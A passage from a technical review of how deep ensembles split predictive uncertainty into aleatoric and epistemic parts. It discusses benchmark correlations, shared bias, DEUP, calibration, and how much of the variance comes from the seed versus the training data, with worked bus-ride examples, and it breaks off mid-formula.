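If the two terms of the split, average entropy and mutual information, measured different things, we would expect some images to score high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, looked for this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50 network and trained it for 50 more passes through the data with each of 18 methods. Both terms can be computed for twelve of these methods, including a five-member deep ensemble, because they produce several predictions or a distribution over predictions.

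For all twelve, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both order the images identically and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two estimates hardly capture different kinds of uncertainty.

Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. The ImageNet study estimated how much by treating disagreement among human annotators as the true noise and correlating it with the variance term of each method's predictions. This correlation was at most 0.45, and the study attributed anything above that to the formulas. It suggested using a separate estimator for each kind of uncertainty, and one such pair had a correlation of only 0.15.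 However, separate estimators don't guarantee a low correlation. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used distinct methods for the two and still found a rank correlation of 0.91 for one model, while *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 in video object tracking.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. If the true uncertainties rise and fall together across images, accurate estimates of them must do so too. They proposed changing one kind at a time, by shuffling a growing share of the training labels to add noise, or by shrinking the training set to add epistemic uncertainty. They then checked how each estimate moved with the resulting loss of accuracy.

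For an ImageNet ensemble trained from scratch, the mutual information had a correlation of only 0.015 with the accuracy lost to label noise. The average entropy did worse, because it should not depend on the size of the training set, yet its correlation with the accuracy lost to smaller training sets was 0.947 in absolute value. On CIFAR-10, the average entropy usually rose as the training set grew, perhaps because networks that fit the labels of a small training set exactly become too confident.

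They also suspect that pretraining distorted the earlier benchmark. When they fine-tuned three members from the same pretrained weights, the members barely disagreed and both estimates responded strongly to both changes. But Mucsányi and colleagues report that they trained the CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and found correlations just as high, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

de Jong and colleagues assume that label noise leaves the true epistemic uncertainty roughly unchanged except in extreme cases. But in the linear regression above, doubling the noise variance from 4 to 8 also doubles the variance of the fitted predictions, from 0.4 to 0.8 at n = 100. A complete measure of epistemic uncertainty should therefore rise with label noise. An ensemble whose members share the same noisy labels can easily miss this increase, so the low correlation of 0.015 may reflect that omission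 more than a clean separation of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

How strongly true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are correlated depends on what counts as epistemic. Paplhám and colleagues used about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image and found a correlation of 0.87 between the noise and all reducible error, including bias. Mucsányi and colleagues had used the same labels but only the variance term, and got at most 0.39. Bias accounts for at least part of the gap, because networks tend to make systematic errors on the images that people find ambiguous. In Mucsányi and colleagues' results, the correlation between bias and noise was above 0.59 for every method.

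For regression, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new labels from known random functions with known noise. They could therefore compute the exact posterior instead of estimating the truth from annotators. The true noise variance and posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. A deep ensemble's estimates of the two had an average correlation of 0.36, which rose to 0.53 when the same kind of ensemble used a different parameterization of the mean and noise outputs.

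Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, conclude that the problem is less severe than the earlier benchmark suggested, at least when posterior variance is the target. The two results are not directly comparable, because a regression network has a separate output for the noise, while a classifier derives both estimates from the same class probabilities. Wizgall and colleagues also warn that the two estimates can be inaccurate even when their correlation is low. For every method they tested, including the ensemble, the epistemic estimate agreed better with the posterior variance than with the expected reducible error, which also includes the gap between the deployed prediction and the posterior mean.

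## Errors that all members share

If every network in an ensemble predicts 11 minutes for a bus ride whose true mean is 10, the ensemble variance is zero but the prediction is a minute too long. Training more members would not correct this error. More data, a different architecture or weaker regularization might, so the error is reducible. The variance would also be zero if the true mean were 11, so it does not reveal the error.

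### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez and colleagues base their case against spread-based estimates on this kind of error. They define epistemic uncertainty as the expected deviation of a prediction from the true distribution of the label, which better data, models or training could reduce. The expected loss splits into noise, bias and variance, and bias is part of that deviation, so it counts as epistemic. But an ensemble supplies only predictions, and no formula can calculate their distance from an unknown truth from the predictions alone, so the epistemic estimate omits the bias. They conclude that the missing bias is counted in the aleatoric estimate, making it too high.

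This argument depends largely on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. Someone who defines it as the width of a posterior can accept the other steps and still call the estimate complete. But there is a good reason to count bias as well. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *DEUP* that more training data can reduce a neural network's bias, because the data affect which functions the training procedure can reach. Bias therefore meets the usual criterion for epistemic uncertainty, which is that more data can reduce it.

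Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources:

| Source | What it is | Bus example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The best function that the network can represent differs from the truth | A straight line cannot follow two rush hours |
| Estimation bias | The average over all retrainings differs from that best function | A penalty on large weights flattens the rush-hour peak in every training run |
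| Data uncertainty | Another training set would give another prediction | Someone records a different month of rides |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another seed would give another prediction | Training starts from different weights |
| Distributional uncertainty | The network meets data from a different source than in training | The city opens a bus lane after the rides were recorded |

Bias consists of approximation error and estimation bias. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, so Jiménez and colleagues think deep learning researchers should worry more about estimation bias, which comes from finite training sets and regularization. Regularization makes a network less sensitive to random variation in its training data, which lowers the variance and raises the bias. The members of an ensemble can therefore agree more closely as their shared error grows.

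The table simplifies this division. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation*, warn against equating the bias/variance split with the approximation/estimation split, as textbooks often do. One reason is that an average of functions may fall outside the class the functions come from. A decision stump, for example, predicts one value below a threshold and another above it. An average of many stumps with different thresholds can rise in many small steps. It may then be closer to the truth than the best single stump, in which case the "estimation bias" is negative.

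A deep ensemble varies only the seed, so its spread measures procedural uncertainty. (Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model can share that model's errors as well.)

### Bias recorded as noise

At a given input, the training loss of a regression ensemble's member is lowest when its noise output s² equals the average squared error of its mean output μ, E[(y − μ)²]. Since y = f(x) + ε, and the noise ε has mean zero and no connection with μ, this equals

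s² = σ² + (f(x) − μ)²

The best noise estimate is therefore the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean, which explains the earlier figure of 5 for a bus network that always predicts 11 minutes.

*One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) derived this result, and Jiménez and colleagues rely on it. The main text of Jiménez and colleagues' paper misprints it as E[(y − μ)²] + σ², which would be correct if y were the label without noise, as in the original derivation. But they use y for the observed label, so their formula counts the noise twice and would give 5 + 4 = 9 for the bus. Their appendix has the correct version.

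An ensemble averages the members' noise estimates. If each member reaches its own minimum, the average is

σ² + (f(x) − μ̄)² + variance of the μᵢ

and the aleatoric term contains the spread as well as the bias. Take the two members that predict 9.59 and 12.41 minutes. Their noise estimates would be about 4.2 and 9.8, which average 7. The ensemble would then report 7 as aleatoric and 2 as epistemic, although the true noise is 4 and the reducible error of a single member is 3 on average.

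The noise estimate includes a bias that all members share only if the network leaves residuals from which it can learn a variance. When the mean output fits every training label exactly, the noise estimate falls towards zero, and neither it nor the spread between members includes the bias. Wong-Toi and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which a strong penalty flattens every member's mean output. The spread is then close to zero, and the noise estimate includes the bias.

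Zhang and colleagues also propose a partial correction, which estimates a separate noise value for each training label and forces these values to average zero over the dataset. If the noise is uniform, this removes the square of the network's average error but leaves the variance of its error across inputs. The correction would therefore fix a network whose predictions are a minute too high at every hour, but not one whose predictions are a minute too high at half the hours and a minute too low at the rest.

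### A curve too steep to learn

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem on artificial data with one input x between 0 and 1 and labels

y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + ε

where the noise variance is x⁴. To the right of x = 0.4, the curve descends smoothly and the noise grows, until its standard deviation reaches 1 at x = 1. Towards the left edge, the curve oscillates faster and faster with almost no noise. It completes about six cycles between x = 0 and x = 0.1, where the standard deviation of the noise is at most 0.01. The inputs come from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which puts only about 3% of them in that stretch, or 15 out of 500.

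A good estimator would give high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty on the left. The deep ensemble, which had ten members with four hidden layers each, did the opposite. Its members made similar errors in fitting the true curve, so their predictions differed little, and their noise estimates were far too high. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the labels resembled noise because they lay roughly symmetrically around the learned curve.

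More data made the ensemble more confident without fixing this. When the training set grew from 100 to 500 examples, the average spread fell from 0.007 to 0.004 and the average bias fell from 0.147 to 0.100. These bias figures are not squared, but the mean of a square is never below the square of the mean, so the average squared bias was at least 0.022 with 100 examples and at least 0.010 with 500, more than twice the spread in both cases. The noise estimates improved on the right but stayed too high on the left.

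Jiménez and colleagues attribute the left-hand error to regularization. There were only about 15 examples for six cycles, so scarce data must be at least as important. The ensemble's spread should still have been larger, because an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should increase when data is scarce.

Their evidence from real data is weaker. They trained networks on 1% of a dataset of 1.2 million New York taxi trips and compared the noise estimates with those of five networks trained on the full dataset. The gap was larger where the bias was larger. But averaged over all test trips, the ensemble's noise variance was 0.1222, compared with 0.1218 for the reference networks. Positive and negative gaps may cancel in these averages, and the reference networks may share some of the bias, so the comparison does not show how much of the bias ends up in the noise estimate in practice.

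For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. The lower bound holds for the average error of single networks if the ensemble is large enough to measure their scatter well. It can fail for the averaged prediction, because averaging removes scatter that the ensemble's spread still includes. Other methods can overestimate the uncertainty by more. On the sine curve with 100 examples, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from an approximate posterior, gave an average epistemic variance of 2.131, although the true mean always lies between −1 and 1.

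### What an exact posterior covers

An ensemble's spread describes how its members' predictions scatter around their own average, so it leaves out any bias that all members share. A Bayesian posterior can include that bias because it describes how possible true values scatter around the prediction.

Suppose an unknown quantity θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone measures it once, with a noise variance of 1, and gets y. The posterior then has mean y/2 and variance 0.5. If the prediction is the posterior mean, its average over all possible measurements is θ/2, so the squared bias is θ²/4. The prediction also scatters with a variance of 1/4, because halving y divides its variance by four. The expected squared error is therefore

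θ²/4 + 1/4

Under the prior, θ² averages 1, so bias contributes 0.25 to the average error. Sampling variance contributes another 0.25, and the sum is exactly the posterior variance of 0.5.

Suppose the members of a deep ensemble estimate θ from an observation y by minimizing (y − θ)² + θ², where the second term is the penalty that corresponds to the prior. The only minimum is at θ = y/2, so every seed leads to the same estimate. The spread is therefore 0, and the ensemble misses all of the posterior uncertainty about θ.

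But the posterior variance accounts for bias only on average over the prior. In this model it is 0.5 after any measurement, however surprising. If θ is 2, the expected squared error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, two and a half times the posterior variance. If θ is 0, the expected squared error is 0.25, half the posterior variance.

The match between average error and posterior variance also depends on having the right prior. If the true values come from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, the average error is 1.25 while the posterior variance remains 0.5. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in 2012 that the ranges a Bayesian calculates can be too narrow or too wide when the model cannot represent the truth. Lahlou and colleagues cite this result and illustrate the problem with a Gaussian process whose training points leave a gap in the middle. The standard deviation in the gap was too small to enclose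 the true function, and after five more training points the standard deviation was almost zero everywhere.

Jiménez and colleagues note that the choice of prior over the weights of a large Bayesian network is rather arbitrary. The defence based on prior averaging is therefore correct for an ideal Bayesian but gives little assurance about a deep ensemble, which has neither an explicit prior nor an exact posterior.

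### When bias and variance rise together

An ensemble's spread could still indicate bias indirectly if bias were large wherever the spread is large. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues report this pattern for classifiers in *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models* (2024). They trained many networks with different initial weights and resampled training sets, and computed the squared bias and variance of the predicted probabilities for each test image.

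Squared bias and variance were roughly proportional among correctly classified images. On logarithmic axes, a straight line with a slope close to 1 explained 97.7% to 99.6% of the variation in variance, depending on the network and dataset. The language model BERT showed the same pattern when fine-tuned to classify questions. A very narrow image network did not show it, and the relationship was stronger in larger networks. For misclassified images, the squared bias was larger than the variance.

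These results depend heavily on how the researchers measured bias. Neal and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, treated the observed label as the truth, which counts label noise as bias. If annotators are split 70 to 30 over an image and every network predicts exactly those probabilities, the networks have neither bias nor variance, but this method gives a squared bias of 0.18 when the observed label is the majority class.

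For correctly classified images, the label is the class with the highest average probability, so one can compute the "bias" from the averaged prediction without knowing the truth. The alignment is therefore between how far the ensemble's average probability for that class falls short of 1 and how much the shortfall varies between networks. If three networks fall short by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 on one image, and by ten times as much on another, both the squared bias and the variance are 100 times larger for the second image. A similar pattern of shortfalls on different scales would be enough to produce a slope of 1.

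In *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023), the preprint of the same paper, the researchers offer two explanations. One is calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose every network is certain of its answer, and 80% of them choose class A while the rest choose B. The average probability of A is 0.8, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the average is calibrated, A is correct for 80% of such inputs. The squared distance from the label is 0.04 when A is correct and 0.64 when B is, and the average of these is

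0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

which equals the variance. If the networks are not certain, the average squared bias, summed over the classes, exceeds the variance by the members' average uncertainty 1 − Σ pₖ².

This equality holds on average over labels, not for each input. In the example, the squared bias is a quarter of the variance when A is correct and four times the variance when B is correct. Calibration therefore explains why bias and variance should be similar overall, but not why they match so closely among correctly classified images.

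Their other explanation relies on neural collapse, in which the internal representations of each class gather around a single point late in training. The researchers model a test image as its class's point plus random noise. For two classes, they show that the squared bias is at most about three times the variance, but their lower limit on the ratio of squared bias to variance approaches zero as the networks become more confident. The model gives an approximate relation at best, and it assumes that a test image lies near the point of its correct class.

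The variance is smaller than the squared bias specifically on the misclassified images, and an ensemble's users do not know in advance which predictions are correct. The pattern also does not hold for every problem. Jiménez and colleagues found that bias was largely uncorrelated with the epistemic estimates on the sine curve, where the true function is known.

### Calibrated spread

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test of whether a spread of predicted probabilities is trustworthy. The test groups inputs by the set of probabilities that the ensemble's members predict, such as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for class A. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the share of inputs that belong to A equals the members' average prediction, which is 0.7 in this example.

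Write r for the actual share of A among such inputs. The average squared error of the members, measured against r, is

average of (r − pᵢ)² = (r − p̄)² + variance of the pᵢ

so it equals the variance exactly when r = p̄. For the members at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, both are 0.08 if the ensemble is epistemically calibrated. This is the sense in which Hoarau holds that a spread can be trusted locally, even if Jiménez and colleagues are right that epistemic uncertainty cannot be estimated globally.

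The paper's impossibility theorem follows from the definition in a few lines. If r always equals the average prediction, then inputs for which the three members predict 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 belong to A 70% of the time, as do inputs for which all three predict 0.7. The spread therefore gives no information about the label beyond what the average gives. Hoarau concludes that an epistemically calibrated model cannot encode bias in its dispersion.

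That conclusion goes further than the proof if bias means the error at each input. Suppose the members predict 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for one group of inputs, and the true probability of A is 1 for half of that group and 0.4 for the other half. In a second group, all members predict 0.7 and the true probability is always 0.7. Both groups meet the definition, yet the averaged prediction is off by 0.3 at every input in the first group and exactly right in the second. The spread therefore identifies the group with the errors. The theorem does rule out using the spread to tell in which direction to correct the average.

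An ensemble can also pass the test for epistemic calibration with zero spread and large errors. If all members predict 0.7 for a group in which 70% of the inputs certainly belong to A and the rest certainly do not, the ensemble passes, but its average squared error against the true probabilities is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Hoarau acknowledges that the test uses frequencies among inputs with the same predictions instead of the true probability at each input. Trusting the spread "locally" thus means trusting it on average over such a group.

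Hoarau scored real models by sorting inputs into 100 groups with similar predictions and measuring the gap between the members' squared error and their variance. On ten yes-or-no tasks made from CIFAR-10, deep ensembles scored about 0.01 or less, where 0 is perfect. By the equation above, this gap is essentially the square of r − p̄, so predicted probabilities can still typically be off by 0.1 when the score is 0.01.

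### Learning the error directly

Since shared errors do not show in the members' disagreement, one can look for them in held-out labels instead. Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, the method that Lahlou and colleagues call DEUP, defines epistemic uncertainty as excess risk: the expected loss of a predictor at an input minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could have there. For squared error, this is

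excess risk = (f(x) − prediction)²

and for cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true class probabilities to the predicted ones. Excess risk includes bias by definition.

The method trains the main predictor and records its loss on held-out examples. It then trains a second model to predict that loss from the input, and subtracts an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss. For the bus prediction of 11 minutes, the second model should output an expected loss of 5. Subtracting the noise variance of 4 leaves an excess risk of 1, which is the squared bias that an ensemble of identical networks would not detect.

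DEUP therefore needs held-out labels and a separate noise estimate, neither of which an ensemble needs to compute its spread. The noise estimate should not come from the network's own variance output, because that output may already contain the bias, and subtracting it from the predicted loss would cancel the bias DEUP is meant to detect. Lahlou and colleagues suggest using repeated labels for the same input or the known error of a measuring instrument. If neither exists, one can set the noise to zero and treat the predicted loss as a pessimistic estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which still ranks inputs sensibly if the noise is about the same everywhere.

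The second model also needs enough held-out labels to estimate the error well. At eight in the morning, the ride takes 8 or 12 minutes with equal probability, so the squared error of the 11-minute prediction is 9 or 1, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. Estimating that mean with a standard error of 0.5 takes 64 rides at that hour, unless the second model can also use data from other hours. Where there are no held-out labels, it has to extrapolate.

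When a system keeps choosing new examples to label, its main predictor keeps changing, so the recorded losses go out of date. Lahlou and colleagues use each new example to measure the current predictor's error before adding it to the training set. They also give the second model extra inputs, such as an estimate of how densely the training data cover the area and the variance of an ensemble or Gaussian process. The second model then learns from the labels how much weight to give the variance as a clue to the error. With both extra inputs, training takes about as much computation as training five networks.

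When Lahlou and colleagues predicted how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, ensembles consistently underestimated the errors, while DEUP got their order of magnitude right. They also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual loss was 0.426 for DEUP and 0.381 for a deep ensemble. DEUP had some advantage in this test because its second model had been trained on losses for unfamiliar images, which the researchers obtained by withholding some of the CIFAR-10 classes from temporary classifiers.

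## Variance from the training data and variance from the seed

The variance in the error formula averages over training sets and seeds, but the members of a deep ensemble differ only in their seeds. How much their spread leaves out depends on how the total divides between these two causes. Write D for the training set and s for the seed. By the law of total variance,

Var(ŷ) = E_D[Var_s(ŷ)] + Var_D(E_s[ŷ])

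The first term, the seed variance, is the variance of the prediction across seeds on one training set, averaged over training sets. The second, the data variance, is the variance of the seed-averaged prediction across training sets.

Suppose two people record bus rides in different months, and each trains two networks. The first month's networks predict 9 and 11 minutes for the eight o'clock bus, and the second month's predict 11 and 13. If these were the only possible outcomes, the mean would be 11 and the variance 2, as before. Within each month the variance is 1, so the seed variance is 1. The monthly means are 10 and 12, so the data variance is also 1. Someone who has only the first month's rides will find a variance of 1 however many networks they train, and can't tell from those networks that another month's rides would have moved the average to 12.

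Averaging the members changes the balance. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, show that

variance of the average of M members = data variance + (seed variance)/M

Averaging five members reduces the variance of the bus prediction from 2 to 1.2. Of that 1.2, the seed contributes 0.2 and the training data contributes 1. The spread among the members stays at about 1, but it comes from the seed and does not include the variance from the data.

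### How much comes from the seed

Jain and Bates argue that the seed accounts for most of the epistemic uncertainty of deep classifiers, which would explain why ensembles work. They start from the mutual information under an exact posterior. For a model fitted to n examples, they show that in large samples

mutual information ≈ (1/2n) Σ σₖ²/pₖ

Here pₖ is the true probability of class k at the input, and σₖ²/n is the variance of the model's estimate of it. They calculate σₖ² from the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one training example determines the parameters. The formula has the same form as Toure and Stephens's approximation, but it also shows that doubling the data halves the mutual information. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, σₖ² is p(1 − p) for both outcomes, so the sum of σₖ²/pₖ is (1 − p) + p = 1. After 100 tosses the mutual information is therefore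 about 0.005 nats, however biased the coin is.

The bootstrap can estimate the Bayesian mutual information without a posterior. Jain and Bates retrain the model many times, giving the training examples new random weights each time, and compute the mutual information across the retrained models. Unlike in bagging, every example stays in the training set, but some count more than others. Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information tends to 1 as n grows.

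Each retrained network also has its own seed, so the estimate has two components. Write p for one network's prediction, p̄_D for the average over seeds on one reweighted dataset, and p̄ for the average over everything. Then

resampling component = H(p̄) − E_D[H(p̄_D)]

seed component = E_D[H(p̄_D) − E_s[H(p)]]

The mutual information of an ordinary deep ensemble is the seed component computed on the original dataset instead of the reweighted ones. To compare the two, Jain and Bates trained B networks on the original dataset and B more on each of B reweighted datasets, for a total of 650 networks when B is 25.

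| Task | Training set | B | Resampling ÷ seed | Ensemble ÷ seed | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images, 10 classes | 25 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million images, 1,000 classes | 10 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC | 900 images of skin lesions, 2 classes | 25 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News | 120,000 news articles, 4 topics | 25 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

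Each ratio is the slope of a line fitted through the origin across test inputs. Jain and Bates trained the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks from random weights, with the ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For ISIC, they trained a small new network on features from a pretrained one, and for AG News, they fine-tuned a small pretrained language model. By these slopes, the seed component makes up between 60% (ISIC) and 90% (CIFAR-10) of the total variance.

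The resampling ratios are probably a little too high. An average over B seeds still contains 1/B of the seed variance, which the calculation attributes to resampling. If mutual information behaves roughly like variance, this adds 1/B to each ratio, and the corrected values would be about 0.07, 0.20, 0.62 and 0.33.

Jain and Bates also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with less data. The ratio rose to 0.22 with a quarter of the images and 0.21 with a twentieth, so the seed still contributed more variance than the data. The ensemble's rank correlation with the seed component fell to 0.87 and 0.79, respectively.

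### Where the theory applies

The proof assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true class probabilities (correct specification) and that only one setting does (identifiability). A large network may come close to meeting the first assumption, but any ordinary network with a hidden layer violates the second, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions look tenuous for deep networks, and that a large-sample theorem is less informative about small datasets.

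A more serious difficulty is that the theorem applies only where the seed hardly matters. It requires training to come very close to the best fit, and identifiability makes that fit unique. Every seed then leads to nearly the same weights, as in least squares, and the seed component becomes negligible beside the resampling component. So the theorem justifies the resampling component as an estimate of Bayesian mutual information, but the seed component was the larger one in the experiments. The measurements are still good evidence about how much retrained networks vary, but they don't establish that a deep ensemble approximates most of the uncertainty in an exact posterior.

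### Fresh training sets

Jiménez and colleagues measured the variance with new training sets instead of reweighted ones. They call the distribution of predictions over both training sets and seeds the "reference distribution". For their sine curve, they drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The total variance averaged 0.041 with 100 examples per dataset and 0.013 with 500. The deep ensemble's variance was much lower, at 0.007 and 0.004 respectively.

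Jiménez and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing data variance, and report that removing data variance from the reference distribution brings it much closer to the ensemble. But they also found seed variance exceeded data variance at almost all inputs. If the seed contributed more than half of the 0.041, it contributed over 0.02, about three times the ensemble's estimate, so something else must also have widened the gap. Training length is one candidate, since they give 500 passes through the data for the reference networks but list 50, 250 and 500 for the ensembles.

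The taxi data give a cleaner comparison. They split the full training data into 100 separate sets of 12,067 trips and trained five networks on each. Their results imply a total variance of 0.0129 (in squared log-duration), of which 0.0096 comes from the seed and 0.0033 from the data. The ratio of data variance to seed variance is 0.34, well inside the range that Jain and Bates found. The ensemble's spread was 0.0083, which is 86% of the seed variance but 64% of the total.

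The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Jain and Bates emphasize that an ensemble captures the larger part of the variance and ranks inputs in much the same order as that part does. Jiménez and colleagues emphasize that the ensemble's variance is too low. Omitting the missing part has little effect on the ranking if that part rises and falls with the seed variance, and the two were strongly correlated on the sine curve. The omission matters more when someone needs the actual size of the error, for example to put an interval around a prediction.

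Their experiments also differ in task, measure and dataset size. Jain and Bates studied classification with 900 to 1.28 million examples, and Jiménez and colleagues studied regression with 50 to 12,067. The difference in measure, mutual information versus variance, probably matters least, because mutual information is close to a weighted variance when members differ only slightly.

Reweighting the data may matter more, because it can hide data variance in networks that fit every label. In the earlier model with two weights and one training example, gradient descent from (3, 1) ends at (6, 4) whether that example counts once or three times, since the fit is perfect either way. The resampling component is therefore zero, even though a fresh label of 12 instead of 10 would have moved the weights to (7, 5). When Jain and Bates used ordinary bootstrap samples, which leave some examples out, the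 ratio rose from 0.11 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.37 to 0.47 on AG News, but fell slightly on ISIC, from 0.66 to 0.61.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) gives an example from training AI agents by reinforcement learning. On the hardest task, the standard deviation of the agents' scores was 0.36 across independently collected batches of training data, compared with 0.18 across subsamples of a single batch. Three of the 10 runs with independent batches failed almost completely, while none of the 24 runs with subsamples did.

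The same study attributes at most 10% of the variance to the seed and 48% to the data on the hardest task, which seems to contradict the dominance of the seed. But the study used the same eight seeds on each of three batches, and counted as seed variance only the effects that were consistent across batches. If a seed helps on one batch and hurts on another, that difference goes into a separate residual. The law of total variance counts this residual as seed variance, which would bring the seed's share on the hardest task to about 52%.

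### Where the data matter as much as the seed

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, found that the data mattered more in regression with small networks. They fitted random forests to real datasets, treated the forests as the truth, and generated new labels from them. On protein structure data, they compared 50 networks trained on the same labels with 50 trained on different labels. Below about 5,000 training examples, the labels contributed more variance than the seed. On four other datasets, they estimated that the ratio of data variance to seed variance was between 0.60 and 0.94. The inputs stayed fixed, so these figures include only the randomness of the labels, and the full data variance would normally be larger.

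Label noise is a more likely reason for the contrast with CIFAR-10 than dataset size. Size alone cannot explain it, because on CIFAR-10 the seed contributed more variance than the training data even with 2,500 images. The labels from the forests contained substantial noise, whereas people seldom disagree about what a CIFAR-10 image shows, so a second set of CIFAR-10 labels would be much like the first.

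Sluijterman and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the missing data variance. They save each member after 70% of its training, then repeat the last 30% with artificial labels drawn from the distribution that the member itself predicts, which makes training take 30% longer. Starting from a late point usually keeps the network near the same solution, so the change in its prediction reflects mainly the new labels. The average squared change estimates the data variance, and they add the members' variance divided by M to get the total. In simulations based on eight datasets, the resulting 80% confidence intervals had more accurate coverage than those of ordinary deep ensembles on seven. The intervals still failed at some inputs where the members shared a large bias.

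### Is seed variance epistemic?

If epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty that can be reduced, seed variance counts as epistemic, because averaging more members reduces it. Jain and Bates therefore suggest that a practitioner may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. That advice is better for someone with a single network than for someone who already has five, because averaging five members leaves only a fifth of the seed variance. By the corrected ratios above, the data variance is then about as large as the remaining seed variance on ImageNet, and larger on ISIC and AG News. More data can also reduce both variances, as Jiménez and colleagues found on the sine curve.

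Researchers classify seed variance as epistemic, as aleatoric, or as a third kind of uncertainty. Huang and colleagues call it procedural variability and define it as the gap between one network's prediction and the average over all seeds. They count it as epistemic, but note that it is present even with infinite data. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, also count it as epistemic and call it algorithmic epistemic uncertainty, which better optimization or ensembling can reduce. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* treats variation in a model's performance between runs as aleatoric because its causes are random. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats algorithmic uncertainty as a third kind and uses "epistemic" only for uncertainty about the environment.

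*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) proposes an aleatoric reading of seed variance, but for predictions this is the least convincing of the three readings. The seed is random, but it doesn't affect how long the bus takes, and averaging over seeds removes its influence. The choice between the other two readings depends on whether a reduction in uncertainty counts only if it comes from additional information, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold. Training a sixth network on the same rides takes more computation but adds no information about buses.

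Huang and colleagues remove seed variance using only one extra network. In very wide networks, the random starting weights shift the final prediction by an amount that does not depend on the labels. They train a second network from the same starting weights, but replace each label with the average output of untrained networks, which is usually zero. The second network learns only the shift, so subtracting its prediction from the first network's removes the shift.

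The model with two weights shows why this works. From the start (3, 1), training on the label 10 gives (6, 4), and training on the label 0 gives (1, −1). The difference is (5, 5). From the start (0, 4), the two results are (3, 7) and (−2, 2), and the difference is again (5, 5). Subtracting the second result from the first gives the same model from every start.

In one artificial regression problem with eight inputs and 1,024 examples, the mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) was 8.5 for a single network, 5.9 for an average of two, 3.8 for an average of five and 2.0 for the corrected network. The corrected network had a lower error than the average of five but required only as much training as two.

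All the corrected models predict 5 for the input (1, 0), where the original models predicted 5, 6 and 3. They agree without any new knowledge, because the single training example still doesn't determine the answer there. Seed variance is therefore an artefact of training when it is counted as part of one network's error. But disagreement between the original models can still be a sign of ignorance about the world. They disagreed at (1, 0), where the data don't determine the answer, and agreed at (2, 2), where any linear model that fits the training example must predict 20.

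The size of the disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights. A member that starts at (a, b) predicts 5 + (a − b)/2 at (1, 0), so doubling all the starting weights doubles each member's distance from 5. This makes the variance four times as large with the same data.

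## What the spread measures in very large networks

Making the networks wider also changes an ensemble's spread without any change in the data. This complicates the Bayesian reading defended by Jain and Bates, which treats seed variance as the variance of a posterior. On another reading, the spread measures how far the prediction would move if the network were much larger. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) compares the two readings in a simplified network whose variance has a formula. Both are correct under an assumption about the network's randomness that ordinary networks violate.

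### A network with random features

The simplified network predicts

h(x) = (1/√D) Σ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

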